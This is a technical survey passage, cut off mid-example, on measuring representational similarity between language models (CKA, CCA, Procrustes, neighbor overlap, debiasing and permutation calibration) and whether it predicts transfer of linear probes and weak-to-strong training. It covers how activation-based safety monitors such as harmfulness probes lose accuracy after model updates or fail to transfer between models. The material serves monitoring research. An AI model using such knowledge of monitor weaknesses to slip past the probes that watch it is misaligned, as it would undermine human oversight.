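# Representational similarity between models as a predictor of transfer in probing and weak supervision

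## Probes, weak labels and what it means for a signal to transfer

Two language models trained separately can form similar internal representations of the same inputs. Researchers call the degree of likeness representational similarity, and it may help predict two kinds of transfer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on one model's internal activity, sometimes works on another model, and researchers can train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. The hypothesis is that both kinds of transfer work better when the two models represent inputs in compatible ways. If so, researchers could measure that compatibility beforehand, without labeled data, to predict which transfers are likely to work.

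### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, typically 30 to 50 in mid-sized models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes in a linear projection of the current vector and adds its output to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

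An activation is the vector a model computes for an input at a given layer and token position. Most work on probe transfer uses activations from the residual stream, often at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of an input from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a statement is true, without changing the model. The probe consists of a weight vector w, the same length as the activation vector x, and a constant b. It classifies an input as positive if the score w · x + b is above a threshold.

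To train a probe, researchers run labeled texts through the model, store the activations and fit w. They usually use logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, generally with a penalty on large weights. A cruder method, the mean-difference probe, takes as its direction the average activation of one class minus that of the other. It requires no optimization and has no settings to tune.

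The recipes differ in how they treat noise. Suppose harmful prompts shift the activations a long way along a direction where activations vary wildly anyway, and a short way along a direction where they otherwise hardly move. The mean-difference probe leans on the long, noisy shift. Logistic regression can lean on the short, clean one. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, put this into one formula:

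w(γ) = Σ(γ)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means, and Σ(γ) blends the within-class covariance of the activations with a multiple of the identity matrix. At γ = 1 only the identity term remains, so w points along the difference between the class means. Near γ = 0 the formula corrects fully for the covariance, as logistic regression does approximately.

The standard score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, which is convenient but sometimes misleading. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested harmfulness probes on updated versions of their model and found a median AUROC loss of only 0.024. But at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the share of harmful prompts caught fell by a median of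 10 percentage points.

For transfer, the model a probe was trained on is the source model and the model it moves to is the target model. The yardstick is a native probe, one trained directly on the target model with target labels. Retention compares the two after subtracting what guessing would earn:

retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes for unsafe answers among six models. On prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails, transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.864 and native probes of the same design reached 0.949. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the transferred probes retained 0.364 / 0.449, or 81%, of the native probes' performance. Dividing the raw AUROCs would give 91%, which overstates retention because a probe that guessed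 at random would get 53%.

Retention can also mislead, partly because it depends on which native probe is the baseline. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether statements are true, Alpman and Altun's transferred mean-difference probes kept 86% of the native mean-difference probe's above-chance AUROC but only 74% of the native logistic probe's. Retention can also be high when the transferred probe is mediocre. On a set of mathematics problems, their transferred probes scored 0.78, compared with 0.79 for native ones.

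### Why nobody can just copy the weights

The most obvious obstacle is that activations can differ in length between models. An activation has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the dot product of a weight vector from one model and an activation from the other is undefined.

Equal widths don't solve the problem, because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Take a model and rotate all its activations by an orthogonal matrix Q (one that preserves lengths and angles, so that QᵀQ is the identity). To compensate, multiply every matrix that takes input from the stream by Qᵀ, and every matrix that adds output to it by Q. A block that computed

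F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

now computes

W_out′ σ(W_in′ Qx) = Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ x) = Q F(x)

The rotation cancels before the nonlinear function σ and returns afterwards. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on compressing models, relies on the general theorem that such a change leaves the transformer's output exactly the same. This depends on the type of normalization between blocks. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result once its learned scales move into the neighboring matrices, while the older LayerNorm treats one direction differently and must be rewritten first.

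Users of the model cannot detect the rotation, but it changes a probe's output. The old weights now compute w · Qx, whereas the correct score is (Qw) · (Qx). In two dimensions, for example, a probe with weights (1, 0) measures a property on the first coordinate. A quarter turn moves that property to the second coordinate, but the probe still measures the first, which now holds something else.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked this on a real model of 200 million parameters. They applied random rotations throughout, and the model's prediction error changed by less than it does between training runs that start from different random seeds. They also found that training makes some coordinates behave differently from others. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, and they tentatively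 suspected that Adam, the standard training algorithm, was the cause. These special coordinates are little help in copying a probe between models, since a special coordinate in one model need not match the coordinate with the same number in another. When Bakker and Louizos copied raw probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, the probes performed at chance.

A rotation is the easy case because anyone who knows Q can undo it. Separately trained models may also differ in what they represent, and no change of coordinates can remove that difference. Methods for moving probes therefore begin by running the same unlabeled inputs, called anchors, through both models to relate their activation spaces.

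### Weak-to-strong training

The other kind of transfer moves labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted an experiment that could stand in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, and they put a small model in the people's place. Their procedure, weak-to-strong training, starts with a small model that learns a task from correct labels. This is the supervisor. It labels fresh examples, and a stronger model, the student, trains on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, the researchers also train the stronger model on correct labels, and the performance it then reaches is the strong ceiling. They summarize the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

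performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

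Those students had all their weights adjusted. Burns and colleagues also ran a version on images in which the student's body stayed frozen. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were newer networks that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each student's fixed activations, with AlexNet's guesses as labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images, the larger student on 64.2%, and the same student with correct labels on 74.9%. The gap recovered is 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. (A smaller student recovered 57.8% and yet classified fewer images correctly, because its ceiling was lower. Like retention, the ratio can rank pairs differently from plain performance.)

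A frozen student with a trained linear head is a probe fitted to weak labels, and this joins the two halves of the subject. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the arrangement out. Let h_w(x) and h_s(x) be the fixed representations of the weak and the strong model, and let f_w be the linear function that the supervisor learned. The student's function f is the one that minimizes the average of

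( f(h_s(x)) − f_w(h_w(x)) )²

plus a penalty on large weights. In both halves, then, someone has a linear function of one model's activations and wants a linear function of another's that does the same job. Moving a probe carries the direction across through some map between the spaces. Weak supervision carries the answers across and lets the student find its own direction. Alpman and Altun in fact tried the second route as a rival to their own method, fitting target probes to the source probe's scores on unlabeled text. With text from the task's own domain it did equally well (a typical AUROC of 0.903 against 0.902), and with general reading passages it fell 0.034 behind.

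The analogy is limited because full training changes the student's representations, while the analogy treats them as frozen. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, linear heads trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, and training the whole model gave 82%. They did find that frozen students followed qualitatively similar trends to fully trained ones. The criteria for success also differ, since a transferred probe does well if it matches a native probe, but a student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers would have recovered none of the performance gap.

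### What a forecast would be good for

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes Google DeepMind runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they read. But a probe is trained on one model's activations, so it may become less accurate when that model is modified or, in a larger change, replaced. In Duan's tests on two models, about 2% of frozen probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC when the model's weights were stored at lower precision, compared with 43% after light fine-tuning with the common LoRA method.

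The simplest remedy is to train a new probe, which Alpman and Altun say takes few resources and is usually preferable if the labeled texts are still available. Transfer is for cases where those texts are deleted, private or owned by another company. In their experiments, a transferred probe was as useful as 4 to 57 labeled examples on the target, depending on the task. Because that is so few, an operator with enough labels to test a transferred probe properly could probably train a native one instead, so a forecast of transfer is useful only if it needs no labels.

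A predictor of transfer would also have to catch failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Bakker and Louizos trained one set of probes to predict whether a model's solution to a math problem would be correct. These probes scored 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing. Probes trained on that model scored about 0.785, so the model did encode the information. Bakker and Louizos leave predicting such failures to future work.

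In practice, weak-to-strong training requires choosing a supervisor. When the stronger system's work is too hard for people to check, there are no correct labels from which to compute the gap recovered. A score calculated from the two models' representations would be one of the few guides to that choice available before training.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Three claims are easy to run together here:

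1. Transfer is possible.
2. More similar pairs of models transfer better.
3. A similarity score measured without labels predicts transfer beyond what simpler predictors already tell.

A single pair of models can show that transfer is possible, provided that the probe beats chance on held-out inputs without using any target labels, or that the student beats its supervisor. It also helps to compare the result with a classifier that sees only the text, since some properties are obvious from the wording, and predicting them is little evidence of shared representations.

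Showing that similar pairs transfer better requires many pairs that vary substantially in similarity and are all tested on the same task. The number of pairs overstates the evidence because pairs share models. Alpman and Altun's 30 source-target pairs come from six models, each appearing in ten pairs, so one unusually easy target improves five results at once. To account for this, they resampled whole models when computing confidence intervals and repeated analyses with one model or one model family left out. They concede that six models is still a small number for these methods.

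The hardest claim to support is that similarity improves predictions of transfer beyond what other known facts about the models provide. Models from one family (one developer's line, with much the same data, tokenizer and design) are likely both to be similar and to exchange probes well, so a similarity score might only indicate that two models belong to the same family. Accuracy is another possible explanation. Across 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset, Bakker and Louizos found that the target's accuracy on the questions was strongly associated with how well probes from other models worked. A fair test would predict transfer from family, size and accuracy, then check whether adding the similarity score improves predictions for models not used in fitting.

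Duan's study has roughly this form but addresses the narrower question of which probes go stale after an update. With whole groups held out, the learned forecasts beat the best table of group averages in three of four settings. For kinds of update absent from the fitting data, their rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.136 higher. However, the forecasts' inputs described the update and the original model and did not include a similarity score between two models.

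## Measuring how alike two models' representations are

Every measure in this section turns two tables of activations into a single number. To build the tables, researchers run the same n inputs through both models and record the activations in X for one model and Y for the other, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. They then subtract each column's average from its entries.

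Because the coordinates are largely arbitrary, the similarity score should stay the same when either model's activations are rotated. It is less obvious which other changes should leave the score the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that doubling every activation should not affect it, but stretching some directions more than others should. The paper points out that such stretching affects training, and that networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. How much the activations vary along a direction is therefore information about the network.

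A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose two models read four prompts, and each model has only two coordinates:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| c | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| d | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

Both models separate a from b on the first coordinate and c from d on the second. Model A spreads a and b further apart, and model B does the same with c and d.

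### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) never matches coordinates across models. It takes the dot product of every pair of inputs within each model, which gives two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and compares those:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the usual linear version. Other versions replace the dot product with a nonlinear similarity. Rotating a representation doesn't change its dot products, and scaling it by a constant cancels out, so neither affects the score.

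In model A, a·a and b·b are 4, a·b is −4, c·c and d·d are 1, and c·d is −1. All other dot products are 0. Model B has the same values with the two pairs swapped. K has four entries of size 4 and four of size 1, because a·b and c·d each appear twice. The squares of its entries sum to 4 × 16 + 4 × 1 = 68, and L has the same sum. Each of the eight nonzero positions contributes 4 to the numerator, so the numerator is 32 and CKA is 32 / 68, or 0.47.

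Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights each direction by its variance in both models, so a few high-variance directions can determine most of the score. Groups of inputs can also have a large effect on the score. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, varied the gap between two clouds of points without changing either cloud's shape, and CKA with a common nonlinear kernel gave the different versions low similarity scores.

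### Four other measures

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a direction in X and a direction in Y whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of directions. A common score is the average squared correlation, where p is the smaller of the two widths:

CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p

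Applying an invertible linear transformation to either model's representations leaves their CCA similarity unchanged. Halving the first coordinate of model A's representations and doubling the second gives model B's representations, so their CCA similarity is 1.

That tolerance makes CCA useless when there are few inputs. If a model has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, some linear function of its activations can usually produce any set of values, one per input, and so correlate perfectly with anything. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every measure with CCA's tolerance gives all such wide representations the same score. With 600 prompts, CCA therefore can't distinguish between models of width 4,096. Two variants, SVCCA and PWCCA, help somewhat by reducing the influence of low-variance directions.

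Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starts, then matched each layer to the most similar layer in another network. The match was the correct counterpart 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with the CCA variants. On transformers, however, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

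**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. It ranks all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest in each model and correlates the two rankings:

RSA = Spearman correlation of D_X(i, j) and D_Y(i, j) over all pairs i < j

Here D is the distance between two inputs. In model A, c and d are the closest pair and a and b the farthest. In model B, a and b are the closest and c and d the farthest. The other four pairs tie in both models, so RSA is −1, the lowest possible score. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui et al., 2022) makes explicit that whether rotation matters depends on the choice of distance. Rotation preserves Euclidean distance but can change correlation distance, which is also popular.

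**Procrustes distance** rotates one set of activations onto the other as well as possible and measures the mismatch that remains:

d = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. The best rotation is Q = VUᵀ, and d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (the sum of the singular values). For the toy models, d² = 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4, so d is 2. The distance can be converted to a similarity with 1 − d/‖Y‖, which gives 0.37. The formula requires tables of equal width, but the narrower one can be padded with zeros. Procrustes is stricter than CKA. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) recasts these measures in terms of linear readouts and proves that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but the converse does not hold.

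**Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap** asks only which inputs are near each other. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first model, and N_Y(i) the same in the second, then

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The overlap depends only on which prompts are among each prompt's k nearest neighbors, so exact distances don't matter. With k = 1, every prompt's nearest neighbor is c or d in model A and a or b in model B. None of the four prompts has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the overlap is 0.

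| Measure | What leaves it unchanged | Toy score |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear transformation | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, overall scaling | 0.47 |
| Procrustes similarity | rotating either model | 0.37 |
| Neighbor overlap | anything that keeps the same nearest neighbors | 0 |
| RSA (Euclidean) | anything that keeps the order of distances | −1 |

The choice of measure matters for real networks too, although four hand-picked points exaggerate how much the measures disagree. ReSi, a benchmark of similarity measures, found that no measure was consistently best. When Islam and colleagues ran its tests, CKA performed best on language models, and their own neighbor-based method did on vision models.

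### How unrelated models can score 0.87

Plain CKA has a serious flaw when there are few inputs compared with coordinates. Suppose two models' representations have d coordinates each, all independent random numbers with variance 1. An input's dot product with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. The dot product of two different inputs is a sum of d terms with random signs, so its typical size is only √d. Both K and L therefore have much larger entries on the diagonal than off it, and this alone makes them look alike.

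In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal entries contribute about n·d², and the remaining products roughly cancel. In the denominator, the squares of each table sum to about n·d² from the diagonal plus n²·d from everything else. So

CKA ≈ n·d² / (n·d² + n²·d) = d / (d + n)

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general formula for unequal widths, which reduces to d / (d + n + 1) when the widths match. With n = 600 inputs and a width of d = 4,096, two unrelated models score about 0.87. Lowering that score to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

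Real activations are less evenly spread than random numbers, so the bias is usually smaller. Replacing d in the argument above with the participation ratio gives a rough estimate of the bias for real models. This ratio is the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals d if all directions vary equally and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. With a participation ratio of 100 and 600 inputs, the bias would be about 0.14.

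Murphy and colleagues show how easily plain CKA can mislead. They compared image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. For magnetic recordings (MEG), plain CKA was as high after shuffling as before. Corrected CKA was near zero in both cases, so the similarity measured by plain CKA had nothing to do with what people were looking at.

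The bias depends on the models' width, so subtracting a constant can't remove it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proved that if two models share anything and the number of inputs stays fixed, plain CKA rises towards 1 as the models get wider, however little they share. A pair of wide models can therefore score higher than a pair of narrow ones just because they are wider.

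### Debiasing and shuffling

Since the diagonals cause the problem, the correction removes them. Let K₀ and L₀ be K and L with zeros on the diagonal, computed from the raw dot products. Let S be the sum of all entries in a table and rᵢ the sum of row i. The debiased estimator replaces the numerator of CKA with

H(K, L) = [ Σ K₀ᵢⱼL₀ᵢⱼ + S(K₀)S(L₀) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − (2/(n−2)) Σ rᵢ(K₀)rᵢ(L₀) ] / (n(n−3))

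and the score becomes

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

The first term compares the dot products between different inputs. The other two terms do the centering without bringing the diagonal back. Unrelated models now score about 0 on average, and scores can be negative. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, a 2026 study of language models' activations, adding random noise to the activations raised plain CKA, and so did shuffling, while debiased CKA stayed near its starting value.

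Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that debiasing can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly matched representations if researchers have sampled only some of the neurons. This is mostly a problem for brain recordings, since anyone with access to a language model can read every coordinate of its representations.

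A permutation test is more general and works with any measure. Gröger and colleagues keep X fixed, shuffle the rows of Y so that inputs no longer match, and recompute the score, at least 200 times. The 95th percentile of these scores (with the real one included) becomes the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

A raw CKA of 0.90 calibrates to only 0.17 when the threshold is 0.88. For CKA, calibration agrees closely with debiasing. Calibrating with 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old consumer graphics card.

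Shuffling can also correct for a bias that debiasing doesn't remove. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and deeper models have more. The highest of that many scores will look good even if all of them are noise. Gröger and colleagues handle this by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and recording the best score every time, so that the threshold and the result both come from searching every pair.

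However, passing the test shows only that the two models' representations have some relationship, which is nearly always true of models that read the same text. Even untrained networks can score higher than trained ones. The test also assumes that inputs are interchangeable, which is false if the set contains, for example, twenty paraphrases of each prompt. In that case, the shuffling has to keep each prompt's paraphrases together.

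### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the recent interest in these measures comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024). The paper proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

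Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a broad set of tasks had similar neighbor structure, while weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, and checking whether the same items ended up as neighbors in both. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with the vision models.

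They also gave a theoretical argument for an idealized case, in which a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs chosen at random. For a model that does this optimally, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If pictures and text were both lossless records of the same events, this logarithm would be the same for both, and so would the dot products. The two representations would then differ only by a rotation.

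Huh and colleagues acknowledge that captions lose much of the information in an image, and they found that more detailed captions increased the overlap. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbors in ten. Chance is about 0.01 with 1,024 items and 10 neighbors each, so the models shared far more neighbors than unrelated models would. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

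Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison with calibrated scores, on 204 pairs of language and vision models. They measured how strongly each score tracked the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models. Debiasing alone left a correlation of 0.65, presumably because it doesn't correct for the search for the best layers. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. All 204 pairs still beat chance on both kinds of measure, but the increase in similarity with model ability weakened or disappeared.

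*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that locality explains this result. Neighbor overlap differs from CKA both in being local and in disregarding exact distances, and either difference could explain the result. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that also disregards exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links the two trees share. After calibration, this measure also rose with ability, and it ranked the 204 pairs almost exactly as neighbor overlap did (a rank correlation of 0.968).

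They then gave shared links less credit when the two models assigned them different distances. At a setting where a 10% mismatch cuts a link's credit to about 39%, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global one 35%. Some loss is inevitable under a stricter rule, but similarity also rose less with model ability as the rule got stricter, at both scales. This suggests that models converge on which inputs belong together, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

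*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested the original trend on a million image–caption pairs instead of 1,024 and found a much weaker link between language ability and overlap. An item's ten nearest neighbors among a million candidates are very close matches, so models must agree on much finer detail to score well. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend holds for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. It also found much greater similarity between models of the same kind than between vision and language models. Probe transfer usually involves two language models, so the low scores between vision and language models probably understate how alike such pairs are.

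### Do language models differ by a rotation?

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation if their data depict the same world and their training pairs up the same states of it. JEPAs are models that learn by predicting the representation of one view from another view. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next token, and for that kind of training, known theory guarantees only a match up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and shrink others.

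In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that certain vectors in different language models match approximately up to a rotation. Unlike ordinary activations, each vector is the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce a particular word, averaged over many contexts. They computed these vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, and compared models from different families using debiased CKA. The average score was 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, against 0.002 with the words shuffled. The models' output word vectors, which involve no intermediate layers, scored 0.64, so a good part of the similarity comes from the vocabulary itself.

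They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding a transferred vector to the second model's activations should make that model favor the corresponding word. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unconstrained linear map, so stretching and shearing added little. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the transferred vectors changed the second model's behavior. But a word's effect on the output is simpler than the properties probes usually read, such as whether a long prompt is harmful, and a rotation that works for words may be less accurate for those properties.

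### Choices that change the score

*Layer.* The rise from 0.50 to 0.78 in Murphy and Brostow's data came entirely from comparing later layers. They compared layers at the same relative depth in each model, which avoids inflating similarity by searching for the best match. For a probe, the relevant layers are the ones where it will be trained and used, even if other layers match better.

*Token position.* Gröger and colleagues averaged each language model's activations over all tokens in the caption. When Murphy and Brostow compared ordinary activations, they used the last token of snippets ending in a chosen word. A similarity score computed from averaged activations may not hold at the last token of a prompt, where probes are often applied.

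Similarity scores depend on the inputs used to compute them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Both the scores and the relative similarity of different pairs changed from one dataset to another, and the scores changed most for pairs in the middle of the range. Models trained without labels gave the most consistent results. Similarity was closely related to differences in task performance on some datasets, but hardly at all on specialized ones. If language models behave the same way, a score computed on encyclopedia articles may be a poor predictor of whether a probe for harmful requests will transfer. The choice of inputs can also make models look alike, because almost any two models will place closely similar prompts near each other. Cui and colleagues propose subtracting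 this shared effect before comparing models.

Extreme activation values can lower similarity scores. Using debiased CKA on the same models and words, Murphy and Brostow got a score of 0.76 for ordinary late-layer activations with the raw values and 0.88 after capping values at the 95th percentile.

*Number of inputs.* More inputs reduce the bias of plain CKA. They also make high neighbor overlap harder to reach if k stays the same, so overlaps from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. CKA compares every input with every other, which is impractical for very large sets. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a collection the size of ImageNet, which has over a million.

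## Why similar geometry should make probes transfer, and where the argument stops

If two models' activations differ only by a known rotation, any linear probe for one can be used on the other, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way leaves its scores unchanged. Real pairs of models match less exactly, and it isn't obvious how much of this guarantee still holds for them. Harvey and colleagues answer part of this question by rewriting the common similarity scores in terms of linear readouts.

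### The best readout for one task

Let X and Y again be the two models' tables of activations, and let z be a list of target values, one for each of the n inputs. For a harmfulness probe, z could be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w that maximize

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the target, and the second is a penalty. They mostly use G(X) = aC + bI, where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance of the activations. The number a sets the penalty on large outputs and b the penalty on large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

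w* = (1/n) G(X)⁻¹ Xᵀz

With a = 1 and b = λ, this is ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty of strength λ on the weights.

The readout's outputs are Xw* = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) X G(X)⁻¹ Xᵀ. This n × n table takes in the target and gives back as much of it as a penalized readout of the model can reproduce. The second model has its own table K_Y and its own outputs K_Y z. The decoding similarity of the two models on this task is the dot product of the two lists of outputs:

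(K_X z)ᵀ(K_Y z) = zᵀ K_X K_Y z

Both tables are n × n, so the models can have different widths.

Each of these readouts is native, meaning it was fitted with labels on its own model, but if native readouts agree on a task, a good transferred probe for that task also exists. Suppose the two lists of outputs have a correlation of 0.9. Then at least one linear function of Y has a correlation of 0.9 with the source probe's scores, and the best such function accounts for at least 0.9² = 81% of their variance. Anyone with enough anchors can find it without labels by fitting a target probe to the source probe's scores, as Alpman and Altun did.

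### Averaging over tasks

Computing zᵀK_XK_Yz still requires the labels z. Harvey and colleagues remove them by averaging over random targets whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs. Written out, zᵀK_XK_Yz is a sum of terms (K_XK_Y)ᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ. On average zᵢzⱼ is 0 for two different inputs and 1 for an input paired with itself, so only the diagonal survives:

average of zᵀK_XK_Yz = Tr(K_XK_Y)

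The choice of penalty then determines which familiar measure comes out.

| Penalty on | Readout | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| weights only (G = bI) | Xᵀz, up to scale | linear CKA |
| outputs only (G = C) | least squares | mean squared canonical correlation |
| both (G = C + λI) | ridge regression | GULP distance |

In the first row, K_X is proportional to XXᵀ, the matrix of dot products between examples. Normalizing the average by each model's agreement with itself gives exactly linear CKA. For a binary target, the readout Xᵀz points along the difference between the class means, so CKA measures how well mean-difference probes on the two models agree, averaged over random tasks. With the same normalization, the second row gives the mean squared canonical correlation for two models of equal width.

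The third row is a distance that Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) introduced in *GULP* to compare representations by how differently ridge regression predicts from them. Its square is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, ‖K_X − K_Y‖². The distance is equivalent to canonical correlation at λ = 0 and behaves much like CKA when λ is large.

They tested the GULP distance on 37 image networks. They gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted a ridge regression on each network's representations, and measured how far each pair of networks differed in their predictions on other images. At every penalty strength they tried, GULP with λ set to that penalty ranked the pairs by this difference better than CKA or canonical correlation did. This is a fair check of the theory but a weak test of its practical use, because the theory averages over exactly this kind of independent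 random label. In a preliminary experiment with logistic regression, which most probes use, GULP failed to predict the differences.

Real properties are also much smoother than random labels. Two paraphrases of a request nearly always share a harmfulness label, but this average treats their labels as unrelated. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula, Tr(K_X K_z K_Y), in which K_z records how strongly the labels of each pair of inputs tend to go together. One could fill in K_z from knowledge of the inputs, without the labels, but they leave this for future work.

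### What a small Procrustes distance guarantees

Procrustes distance doesn't come out of the average directly, but it does constrain it. Scale both sets of activations to a total size of 1, after applying the same penalty as the readouts. Let P be the Procrustes distance between them and D² the average squared difference between the readouts' outputs. Then

P⁴ / R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the two tables differ. Here it is always at least 2.

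The right-hand side shows that if P is small, the readouts must be close on average. The converse depends on R. When D² is 0.01, the left-hand side limits P to 0.38 if R is 2, but P can be as high as 1 if R is 100, on a scale that ends at about 1.41. The converse therefore fails when the representations differ slightly in many directions, because each difference barely changes an average over tasks, but the Procrustes distance adds them up.

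### CKA of 0.9999 and a probe at chance

All these results are about averages over tasks, but a probe has only one task. The result for one task can be far from the average, as a small example shows.

Model X has two independent features. The first has variance 100 and could be the topic of a prompt. The second has variance 1 and could be whether the prompt is harmful. Model Y has the same first feature, but in place of the second it has unrelated noise, also with variance 1.

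The covariance between the two models has a single nonzero entry, the 100 for the shared feature. The numerator of CKA is the square of that, 10,000. The denominator is √(100² + 1²) for each model, multiplied together, which makes 10,001. So

CKA = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

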